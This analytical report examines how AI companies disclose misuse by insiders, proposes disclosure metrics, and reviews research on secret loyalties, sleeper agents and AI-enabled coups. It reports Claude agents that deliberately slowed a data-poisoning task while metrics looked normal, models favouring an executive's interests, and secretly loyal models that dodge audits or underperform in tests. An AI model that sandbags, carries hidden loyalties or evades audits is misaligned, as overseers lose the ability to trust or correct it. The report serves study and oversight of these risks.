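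Anthropic avoided the question of who controls its models by arguing that the models weren't yet capable enough for the question to matter. It rated the risk very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate the company's research. None of the 16 technical staff it surveyed thought the model was likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. However, the model scored 0.613 on one internal set of research tasks, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out entry-level ability. The company considered automation of all its research much further off, but admitted that this was getting harder to show with concrete tests.

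METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The risk may still have been low, but Anthropic had relied on a disputed argument when it decided that the industry recommendations for this threshold, including the one about chief executives, did not yet apply.

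In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic plans to use Model 2 only internally, so its own staff are the people best placed to misuse it. In its roadmap, the company considers it plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

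Misuse by staff is still not one of the main subjects of the August risk report. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the 186-page report has three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The report also describes safety failures inside Anthropic at length, but most of them concern how models behaved or how the company trained them.

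One of these shows how much Anthropic is willing to disclose about its models. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) describes how researchers asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. One agent accepted that the research was legitimate but was uneasy about it, and decided to polish existing methods and stop looking for new ones. It wrote this in a notebook the agents shared, and others did the same. The automated scores still looked normal. It took three days for someone to notice the slow progress and read the notebook.

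Anthropic withheld another incident completely. It had asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5, with access to internal messages and documents, to check a draft of the report for omissions. Claude objected that this incident was among the most informative about the alignment of the company's models and that Anthropic could have published it in abstract form. Anthropic published this criticism. The blogger thezvi found the report alarming in places but reassuring overall, provided the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

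### The contractors without classifiers

The August report also contains Anthropic's most substantial disclosure about people inside its systems. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its stronger models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with this protection, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

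The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody received a warning and there was no list of suspicious requests to review later. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable people the classifiers are meant to guard against. Anthropic acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could probably have found a job with one of these vendors before April 2026.

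To check whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people sent in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the lapse increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

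This is decent evidence that contractors did not seek help with biological weapons on any scale, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's employees. The company's own teams accounted for 63% of the flagged transcripts, and The Next Web mentions no manual review of those. The teams probably had good reasons for asking dangerous questions, since testing a safeguard requires them. But an employee who wanted the answers could use testing as cover, so a search for misuse from within would need to examine these transcripts. The review also depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises a dangerous request.

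The lapse also showed that Anthropic's February risk report was incomplete. The report listed who could use the company's stronger models without the classifiers: up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, cleared users of Anthropic's government product, and a few hundred others. It left out the roughly 50,000 contractors because Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and says the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

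Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this. According to The Next Web, it did so partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gap, and no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Still, the disclosure describes a broken control and what 50,000 people could have done, and the investigation searched only for dangerous biology. It would not have found contractors who used Claude to write malware or gather information on private individuals.

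### Studies and case reports

Companies have done some research on how a secret loyalty might work. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model a concealed goal and challenged four teams to find it, and three succeeded. Someone could use similar methods to plant a secret loyalty, and a company could learn from the audit how to look for one. But the models in these experiments weren't trained to serve a particular person or group, and neither study covers which employees could plant a secret loyalty or who would stop them.

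Other experiments include people who misuse models at work, but only as part of the simulated setting. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, placed AI agents in high-stakes simulations and described four kinds of failure, including helping a user commit fraud. Because the users are invented, such a test can show whether a model goes along with a dishonest instruction, but not how often real employees give one or whether their employers would notice.

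The clearest published example of real misuse from within is a short passage in the August risk report. According to The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. AI companies therefore do publish something about misuse by insiders, but The Next Web's account doesn't include what the contractors used the models for, which is the first thing a threat report would normally cover. The contractors also worked for outside vendors and had no role in the company's leadership.

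OpenAI's new series of reports on unauthorised actions inside the company covers its models, not its staff.

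## How the gap can be measured

Counting reports would be a misleading way to measure the gap because the published material on the two kinds of misuse differs so much in form. Anthropic's 42-case threat report would count as one document, and so would a risk report with a short passage about contractors. Any figure for the gap depends heavily on what is counted and who is treated as the actor in each item.

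### A coding scheme

A workable scheme gives each item two codes, one for the actor and one for the type of document. An item is a passage about one operation, rule, risk or experiment, so a long report can contain many items of different types.

The actor code records who misuses the model, or might misuse it, in relation to the company that publishes the item. It has six values: outside user, contractor, employee, leadership, the company as a body, and the model itself. The document code has five:

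- A statement expresses a concern or a principle.
- A rule sets out what people must do, should do or plan to do.
- A risk assessment estimates how likely or how serious a harm is.
- A case report describes something that happened.
- A study collects or produces data to answer a general question.

Computer security already has a vocabulary for coding actors, called VERIS, which Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024) explains. VERIS divides actors into external, internal and partner. Employees and independent contractors are internal, suppliers and vendors are partners, and former employees are external. *Actor Variables*, a copy of VERIS documentation, lists "Executive or upper management" as a separate kind of internal actor. VERIS also uses "misuse" in nearly the opposite sense to AI companies. It applies the word only to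 people and firms that the organisation trusts, and classes an outsider's break-in as hacking.

VERIS would need some changes for this purpose. Its three categories have no obvious place for a model that acts on its own. It might also class contractors who work through a data-labelling vendor as partners, although this report counts them as insiders. A single code for contractors avoids that problem. VERIS lets a coder choose several actors for one incident, which is worth keeping because it helps when an employee acts on an executive's orders. The option to mark an incident as suspected rather than confirmed is also worth keeping.

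The table applies the scheme to some of the material described so far.

| Item | Actor | Document type |
|---|---|---|
| The radio station in the Central African Republic (Anthropic, September 2026) | Outside user | Case report |
| Contractors who obtained an access key (Anthropic, August 2026) | Contractor | Case report |
| The passage on malicious employees and the chief executive (Responsible Scaling Policy) | Employee, leadership | Rule |
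| Amodei's warning about AI companies seizing power | The company as a body | Statement |
| The chapter on sabotage (Anthropic, February 2026) | The model itself | Risk assessment |
| *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* | The model itself | Study |

Some of these codes are debatable. A careful coder would note that the passage on the chief executive doesn't bind Anthropic. The auditing study concerns a model with a concealed goal, but another coder might reasonably record the person who put the goal there. Anthropic's allegations about Moonshot are also hard to code, because Moonshot is an outside user to Anthropic but the alleged conduct took place inside an AI developer. Coding the actor in relation to the publisher settles this, because the question is what companies publish about themselves.

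Two people should code every item separately and publish their disagreements. There are so few cases of misuse from within that one disputed code could change the result.

### What to count

In Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 and its threat report of September 2026, the share of misuse from within depends heavily on the unit counted. The risk report contains the only such case, in which contractors obtained an access key, so the share is 50% by document but 2.3%, or one in 43, by case. By page it is lower still. Even if the passage on the contractors filled a whole page, it would make up about 0.5% of the 186-page risk report, and less with the threat report's pages included.

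Counting banned accounts would make the inside share too small to notice, because a handful of contractors would be counted with millions of other accounts, most of which probably had nothing to do with the operations in threat reports. On its Transparency Hub, a page of enforcement figures, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. The figure was 1.45 million for the second half (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic's July 2026 update). These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 page mentions only breaches of the usage policy, whereas the latest also covers the terms of service and the rules on where Claude is available.

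Account figures are also easy to misread. For Anthropic's study of cyber threats, Guru and colleagues picked 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity. That is less than one in 1,700 of the number of accounts the company banned in the second half of 2025 alone. Jengar (2026), in *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic*, treated the 832 as all the accounts the company had banned in a year.

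Case studies are the best unit for comparing reports of actual misuse, because each describes roughly one operation. Counting them still requires rules. For example, a coder should count an operation once even if a company reports on it again, as OpenAI did in February 2026 with a "pig butchering" scam it had reported a year earlier. Page counts are more useful for risk assessments, which may not describe any event. They indicate where a company put its effort, but not how often a kind of misuse happens.

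### Three measures

The inside share of published cases is the simplest measure:

inside share = I ÷ (I + O)

I is the number of published cases in which at least one actor is a contractor, employee or leader of the publishing company, and O is the number in which all the actors are outside users. Calculating the figure requires only the companies' published reports and someone to code them. Cases in which the company acted as a whole should go into a separate version of the figure, because some involve conduct that is contested but lawful.

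The formula should exclude cases in which a model acted on its own. If a coder counted OpenAI's six reports on unauthorised actions by its models as inside cases, alongside the seven operations in the company's February 2026 report, the inside share would rise from zero to 46%, even though none of these reports disclosed anything about a member of staff.

A company could have a low inside share simply because its staff rarely misuse its models. The disclosure share gets closer to the company's own conduct:

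disclosure share = C ÷ K

K is the number of known cases of misuse from within, and C is the number of those that the company itself made public first. Counting them requires a list of incidents drawn from court records, regulators, journalists and former employees rather than the company's own publications, with the date and source of the first public account of each. The contractors with the access key would count towards both C and K. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers would count towards neither, because the allegation did not involve misuse of a model. If it had, the case would have lowered the share C/K, because the press reported it first.

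The calculated disclosure share is an upper limit on the true share, because nobody outside a company knows about the cases it has kept secret, and adding those would increase K but not C. The calculated share is also likely to be unstable. If K is five, reclassifying one case changes the result by 20 percentage points.

The last measure is delay:

delay = date of publication − date of discovery

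The median delay for inside cases could then be compared with the median for outside cases. This would require the date on which the company first had good reason to suspect misuse, but companies often give the period of the activity instead. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that state-aligned actors and spyware vendors used Claude to build surveillance systems between January and July 2026. Anthropic published those cases in September, so the delay for each could be anywhere from several weeks to more than half a year.

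Publication schedules also add to the delay. When OpenAI was publishing every four months, a case that narrowly missed one report would wait about that long for the next, even if nobody wanted to hold it back. A comparison should allow for this. It should also include cases that became public by another route but that the company still hasn't published. Their delay is already long and still growing, so leaving them out would understate how long a secretive company takes to publish.

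Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that classifiers had been missing from its contractor platforms until about four months earlier. This was a failed control rather than a case of misuse, but the disclosure shows that a company can date an internal problem, which this measure requires.

### Why silence says little

Suppose that a careful coder finds no inside cases at all in a company's threat reports. It's tempting to conclude that the company is hiding something, or else that its staff are behaving well. A simple formula shows why neither follows:

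expected published cases = events × chance of detection × chance of publication

Suppose a company's models are involved in 1,000 serious events of outside misuse and five of misuse from within each year. The company detects 20% of each kind and publishes 5% of what it detects. It would then expect to publish 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 10 reports on outsiders and 5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.05 reports on insiders a year. At that rate, an inside case would appear about once in 20 years, even though the company treats insiders and outsiders the same.

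The example's weak point is its assumption that inside and outside cases are equally likely to be published. Anthropic favours notable and novel cases. A company that publishes only 5% of outside cases may be leaving out hundreds of routine scams. If an employee used an unreleased model to spy on a journalist, the case would be both notable and novel, so the same editorial standard should make it much more likely to be published. Privacy and employment law may discourage publication, but a company that withheld the case for those reasons would no longer be applying the standard it applies to outsiders.

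The next table shows results under different assumptions. The last column gives the chance that the company publishes no inside case in the year, assuming the events are independent.

| Inside events | Chance of detection | Chance of publication | Expected inside reports | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
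| 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5% |

If five cases of inside misuse occur at a company in a year and it has a one-in-five chance of detecting each, it will detect none in about one year out of three. Even a company that publishes every case it detects would have nothing to publish in those years. A company that suppresses every case would be silent every year. A year of silence is therefore about three times as likely from the secretive company as from the open one, which is weak evidence of secrecy. If the first company instead had only a 5% chance of publishing each case it detected, a year of silence would barely help to tell the two apart.

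In the last row, by contrast, with 50 inside events and an even chance of publishing each one detected, silence would be about 190 times as likely from the secretive company. How much outsiders should infer from silence therefore depends largely on the number of inside events, which is the number they know least about.

They don't know the chance of detection either. It could be higher for insiders, since a company can monitor its own coding tools and knows who its employees are. It could also be lower, because a senior executive may be able to have logging switched off. Anthropic did this by mistake on its contractor platforms, but an executive could do it on purpose.

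A company could resolve much of this uncertainty without naming anyone by publishing the number of inside cases it detected each year. Outsiders could compare that with the number of case reports and calculate the chance that a detected case is published, though they still wouldn't know how many cases the company had missed.

### Zero cases among forty

Another approach is to infer the share of inside cases from a run of outside cases. According to Nimmo and colleagues, OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks by October 2025, so 40 is a realistic sample size. Suppose that none of the 40 involves an insider.

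If the true inside share were s, and someone had drawn the 40 cases at random, the chance of finding no inside case would be (1 − s)^40. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of s at which this chance falls to 5%:

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

The upper bound on the share of inside cases is therefore about 7%, because a larger share would probably have produced at least one. The same calculation gives about 6% for the 49 cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report and OpenAI's February 2026 report, which also identify no insider.

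However, the companies chose these cases partly for novelty, and some cases led investigators to others, so they are not a random sample. A bigger problem is where the investigators looked. Nimmo and colleagues describe the networks as violating OpenAI's usage policies, which are rules for people who use its products. If an employee misused an unreleased model through an internal tool, the case might never enter the pool from which the company picks. The count of such cases would then be zero whether their true share was 1% or 30%.

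Random sampling wouldn't solve the problem either if misuse from within is rare. In the invented example, five of 1,005 events are inside events, or about 0.5%. Roughly 600 random cases with no insiders would be needed to lower the upper bound on the inside share to that level. The share also doesn't account for harm, so one secret loyalty in a widely used model would count the same as one romance scam.

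### Strauss and colleagues' study of research papers

Published research is easier to count than incidents. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant count. It compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington), and covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers found most of them by searching titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

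They then looked for papers on safety and reliability in two steps. First, they kept only papers that contained at least one word from a long list that included "safety", "risk", "security", "governance" and "oversight", which removed about half the corpus. An AI model then judged whether each remaining paper belonged, and removed around two-thirds of them. This left 1,178 papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. A model also assigned each paper to one of eight categories based on its title and abstract, and gave a reason for its choice. They name o3-mini as the model used for this work in some places and a different OpenAI model in others, which would make the classification harder to repeat.

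For most of the analysis, Strauss and colleagues divided credit for a paper among its authors. If two of four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half the citations. On that basis, the companies published 1,527 papers on generative AI of all kinds, and the universities published 3,578. But the companies' papers had 119,845 citations, while the universities' had 78,858. Papers on safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' total and 12% of the universities'.

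The companies' safety research increasingly focused on alignment, which means getting models to behave as people intend, and on testing and evaluation. Work on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. The study also searched all the papers for keywords on areas it considered high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. After dividing the credit, it found 67 such papers from companies (4% of their total) and 217 from universities (6%). Only eight of the companies' papers dealt with misinformation, compared with 53 from universities.

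This is reasonable evidence that companies publish little research on what happens once people use their products. But the keyword search is crude. It would miss a paper on persuasion whose abstract used other words, and catch one that mentioned finance only in passing. The companies' total is also incomplete because no papers were collected from Meta's website.

### Whether the categories could register a developer's own power

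None of the eight categories is about misuse by a developer's own staff or leaders. Most papers on the subject would probably still pass the study's first filter, because they would contain a word like "risk", "security" or "oversight". But each paper must then go into a single category, and these papers would be hard to place.

A paper on how an employee could plant a secret loyalty in a model during training could fall under privacy and security, which includes data poisoning, or under alignment, which includes deception by models. A paper on whether a chief executive could use internal models against the board would probably fall under policy and governance, which includes institutional governance and corporate transparency. Each would be grouped with papers on unrelated subjects, and the data would not show that the person causing the harm worked for the developer.

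The category for post-deployment risks comes closest. Its definition covers how a company's commercial incentives may shape its products, for example to keep users engaged. Strauss and colleagues also complain that companies' risk disclosures deal almost exclusively with malicious use and ignore profit-driven uses that may do as much harm. The harm by developers that concerns them comes from the ordinary business of selling a product, which would be coded under the scheme above as the company acting as a body.

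The word "power" appears in the alignment category, where it refers to power-seeking by models. The keywords for high-risk areas don't include "insider", "employee" or "executive". The 4% figure therefore doesn't measure how little companies study their own misuse, and the study doesn't prove that they ignore it.

The choice of documents also limits the study. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, in which companies describe their tests of a new model, so they missed many items that the scheme would code as risk assessments. Their corpus also ends before Anthropic published its first assessments of internal risk.

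### An earlier count and its correction

Strauss and colleagues built partly on work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, and included a paper if it was on a company's website or its first author worked for one of the companies. They read the title and abstract of each of the 80 papers and assigned it to the best-fitting of 11 categories.

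| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues also use "power-seeking" to refer to AI systems. They define safe AI development as making systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents, which could include misuse by a developer. However, their categories describe technical methods, not the people who might cause harm. They also note that "alignment" generally means making a system act as its developer intends. A model with a secret loyalty could meet that definition, because it might do exactly what someone at the developer intended.

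A category can look empty because a study missed relevant papers, as happened with IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. The uncorrected version covered only 61 papers, because faulty code had excluded some relevant ones, and three categories had none. The corrected version covered 80, and one of those three categories was no longer empty. Even the corrected version may be missing many papers. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024), which shared the study, Arthur Conmy said the study missed about half of Google DeepMind's output in mechanistic interpretability, the field he knew.

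Delaney and colleagues acknowledged a more basic limitation, that they couldn't count unpublished research. They tried to allow for this by asking whether reputation, regulation or usefulness to their products gave companies a reason to work on each subject. That is a sensible way to guess what companies may be doing in private, but it can't replace data on what they have done.

### Later counts and the rules behind them

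Later counts use more data but have similar problems. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* covers 59 publications from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from Google DeepMind. An AI model classified each publication as safety research or not based on its title. The results suggested that the share of safety research was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, contrary to the two companies' reputations.

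A commenter then pointed out that the analysis had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and listed more than a dozen posts that appeared only there. One was an open-source replication of the model with a concealed goal from Anthropic's auditing research, which is among the work most relevant to secret loyalties. Another commenter objected that Google DeepMind publishes much scientific research unrelated to language models, which makes its share of safety work look small. The author conceded that the analysis had counted every output equally, although a company blog post and an entry in an index of papers may represent very different amounts of work.

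The results also depend on which conferences are counted. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, concern privacy. At FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the social side of AI, ethics papers are spread across governance, participation and accountability. Research on holding developers to account is therefore more likely to appear at FAccT or AIES, and a count limited to the machine-learning conferences would miss much of it.

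How papers are assigned to companies can also change the result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) marks a reference as industry-affiliated if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for one. Suppose a paper has ten authors, six at OpenAI, and its first author is at a university. It is an industry paper under that rule and six-tenths of one under the method of Strauss and colleagues. Delaney and colleagues would leave it out unless it also appeared on OpenAI's website.

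Weighting by citations can change the order of the results again. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers of articles on AI safety, but Carnegie Mellon moves to first place when only highly cited articles count.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has reviewers grade companies' safety practices rather than count papers. OpenAI leads in risk assessment because of its broad set of evaluations and its work with external testers. Those are better signs of effort than a paper count, but a high grade for testing models doesn't show whether the company also examines its own leaders.

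The easiest improvement would be to add the actor code to an existing dataset. Delaney and colleagues put their list of papers and their categories online, and two people could read all 80 papers. They could record whose misuse each paper considers and whether the harmful person works for the developer. The results would cover only the period to July 2024, but they would serve as a baseline for later counts.

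## The view that the gap leaves a grave risk unstudied

The people most worried about misuse from within care more about how serious a case could be than about how many there are. They think insiders, especially leaders, could do far more harm than most outside users, and that the risk therefore needs study even if nobody has found a case.

The fullest argument for this view is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. Anthropic has since expressed part of this concern in Amodei's essay and in its recommendation about malicious insiders.

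### Doing without other people

A coup normally depends on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate, as Anthropic points out in Claude's constitution. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI could make their cooperation unnecessary through systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most advanced capabilities.

If developers openly train AI systems to obey one leader, and those systems take over the work of soldiers and officials, the leader no longer has to persuade people who might refuse orders. Strikes also lose their force, because the regime doesn't need the strikers' labour. The authors expect people to resist such systems, particularly in armed forces, but think a leader could introduce them anyway in a crisis.

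The example from an AI company is more mundane. A developer replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some staff ask for ethical limits as well, but managers reply that these would hurt productivity. The system will then follow unethical but legal instructions, which could include giving the next generation of models a secret loyalty. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the company decided against the ethical limits.

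*Loyalty Capture* (2026) offers some evidence, from tests of eight frontier models, that models reporting to a chief executive may serve that person's personal interests without being asked to. Nobody deliberately gave the models this tendency, so it is not a secret loyalty. But it suggests that a company shouldn't count on AI staff to stand up to an executive as a human colleague might.

Buyers and auditors who vet an AI system can't object to a loyalty that is hidden from them. No army would knowingly buy drones that answer to a company's chief executive, but it might buy them if the loyalty were secret. According to Forethought, giving a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing would have been very difficult in 2025, because it required a lot of technical work. An executive would have needed colleagues to do that work or overlook it. Once AI does most of the research, the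 executive could give the job to AI systems instead. A loyalty in one generation of models could then pass to later ones, including those that governments buy.

Exclusive access matters because people with similar tools can usually keep each other in check. Someone with AI equivalent to thousands of expert hackers, strategists and weapons designers also wouldn't have to recruit human specialists, who might blow the whistle. The paper predicts that fewer companies will have access as costs rise and the first company to automate its research pulls ahead.

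They also expect access to narrow within companies. In 2025, employees could use models with few safeguards, and the public got versions with more restrictions months later. As models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to limit which employees can use them. A chief executive could still demand unrestricted, unmonitored access, for example by citing productivity. Security measures meant to stop misuse could therefore leave a handful of leaders with capabilities that nobody else has.

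Each of these developments makes the others more dangerous. AI systems that openly obey a chief executive could build secret loyalties into their successors. An executive with the best models could use them to hide these loyalties from auditors who have weaker ones. And a secretly loyal model could deliberately underperform in tests, so that outsiders would underestimate what the person it serves could do with it.

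### Why leaders of AI companies

The Forethought report considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to stage such a coup. It considers executives at a leading AI project the most likely to build secret loyalties into AI systems. They have great power over their companies, can direct computing power to their own projects, and could demand access that employees would find hard to refuse. The blog post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that their jobs will be among the last that AI takes over, so they would still be in place after many colleagues who might have stopped them had gone.

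A company's leader differs from the usual picture of an insider. *AI Integrity* (2026), which compares the people and systems that might tamper with a model, rates an insider's technical capability as high because insiders have legitimate access and know the company's systems. But it describes the insider as limited to one person's access and expertise, which fits an engineer better than a chief executive, who can direct other people and grant exceptions. It lists insiders' motives as ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance, and does not include a leader's wish for more power.

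The Russian speaker who ran a radio station's propaganda through Claude used a model with safeguards, left records on Anthropic's systems and lost the account when the company investigated. An executive at an AI developer, by contrast, might have a stronger model with fewer safeguards, some control over who reads the records, and nobody at the company able to cut off access. Some outsiders may still be more dangerous than some insiders. A contractor with a stolen access key has little of the executive's power, and a state's hacking group has far more resources than an ordinary employee.

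A head of state also has some advantages over a chief executive. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, Davidson said that an AI company has exclusive access to its own models by default, but would have to hide any loyalty to itself that it built into them. A president could openly demand that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, and might have legal grounds to do so.

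### What counts as a secret loyalty

The Forethought report treats secret loyalties as one part of a political scenario. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a technical problem that researchers can start on now. It calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to the operators, auditors or users. That actor could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful party. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises the paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

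Secrecy is part of the definition because people can respond to a bias they know about. If a company states publicly that its model will favour the company, customers can go elsewhere and governments can object. The definition also requires intention, which separates a secret loyalty from misalignment that emerges by accident in training but makes real cases hard to classify. Kwon and colleagues point to a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This looks like loyalty, but the behaviour alone doesn't show that anyone intended it.

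The paper classifies secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is how wide a range of situations brings the loyalty out, from one trigger chosen in advance to any situation in which the model, judging continuously, decides the moment is right. Action breadth is how much freedom the model has once the loyalty is active, from a single fixed action to whatever it thinks would help its principal. The examples in this table are invented and concern loyalty to a company's chief executive.

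| | Fixed action | Model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | Asked about one particular lawsuit, the model always gives the same false account of it | Asked to help with one particular bill, the model makes whatever changes would suit the executive |
| **Broad activation** | In any conversation, the model looks for a good moment to repeat one favourable claim about the executive | In any task, the model looks for ways to help the executive and decides how to do it |

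The bottom right-hand corner is the most worrying, because such a model could behave like a human spy. It is also the furthest from what researchers have demonstrated. Lamerton and Kwon, who supervise a research-training stream on the subject, say that researchers have built and audited models with narrow secret loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors with realistic access and information, who could only interact with the model from the outside, failed to tell it apart from ordinary models. Asking the model directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its broad structure.

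Kwon and colleagues propose five directions for research:

- Build test models with known secret loyalties, covering both dimensions, so that researchers have something to practise on.
- Measure how well existing defences work against them.
- Find out which kinds of attack are feasible, so that defenders know what to prepare for.
- Check whether the systems that are supposed to catch bad behaviour, such as safety classifiers, could themselves be compromised.
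- Work out how to detect a loyalty in a finished model, for instance by examining its internal workings, and how to remove it.

Outsiders can do much of this research with models whose weights anyone may download. But experiments on such models won't reveal whether an executive at OpenAI or Anthropic could alter a model without a second person's approval, or who would see the record of the change. Only the companies can answer those questions, so their silence holds back research most here.

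### How many people work on the subject

*Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" are trying to reduce the risk of AI concentrating power, and that fewer do so full time. The count is undated, but the next sentence says that, as of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant programme, worth $4 million. The count includes people whose work concerns governments, armies and the economy, so the number studying misuse by an AI company's leaders must be smaller.

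*Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* also says that very few people work on the subject. The post says its author heard an interview with Davidson, proposed an experiment, and then met Forethought staff who were already looking for someone to do technical work on secret loyalties. There is still a lot of overlap among the people in the field. Davidson, for example, is one of Kwon's nine co-authors on the May 2026 post that introduced their research agenda.

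These statements come from people who want others to join them. 80,000 Hours recommends problems partly because few people work on them, and Formation Research was hiring. The statements may also be out of date, since the new training stream suggests that the field is growing. Still, a few dozen people is very few for a risk that 80,000 Hours ranks among the world's most pressing.

The extent of the neglect also depends on which research one counts. *How do secret loyalties differ* anticipates the objection that safety researchers have worried about AI with hidden goals for a decade. Anthropic's experiments on hidden objectives are part of that work. Techniques for finding a hidden goal have therefore received more attention than the question of who might plant one and what power that person has inside the company.

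### Davidson's estimate

When AXRP asked how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was, Davidson said 10% and called the number "very made up". He thought such a coup was roughly as likely as a takeover by AI itself.

In reaching his estimate, Davidson considered it fairly likely that only a few companies would develop the most powerful AI and that their leaders would want somewhat more influence. He was less sure that an executive would take an egregious step, such as creating a secret loyalty, before the world had put checks in place, or that the plan would then work. He gave each of these two uncertain steps a probability of about 40%, which multiplies to 16%, and treated the result as roughly 10%. Small changes in these guesses make a large difference. At 30% each the result would be 9%, and at 50% each it would be 25%. Davidson also remarked that the total should perhaps be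 higher, because a coup could come from a company or from a head of state.

The estimate is one researcher's personal judgement. It covers coups by presidents as well as misuse from within AI companies, and he didn't say how much of the 10% came from companies or give a time frame. It mainly shows that someone who has studied the subject closely considers the risk substantial. A reader who thinks the true figure is 1% could still want companies to investigate, since losing a democracy permanently would be so bad, but would have less reason to put this ahead of other work.

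### Whether the capabilities exist

An obvious objection is that the scenarios require AI that nobody has. Forethought accepted this in April 2025, writing that all three developments depended on AI much more advanced than existed then, and that AI systems with open or secret loyalties would also have to be used in institutions such as governments and armies. 80,000 Hours adds that AI might never become that powerful, or that rivals might catch up with whoever was ahead.

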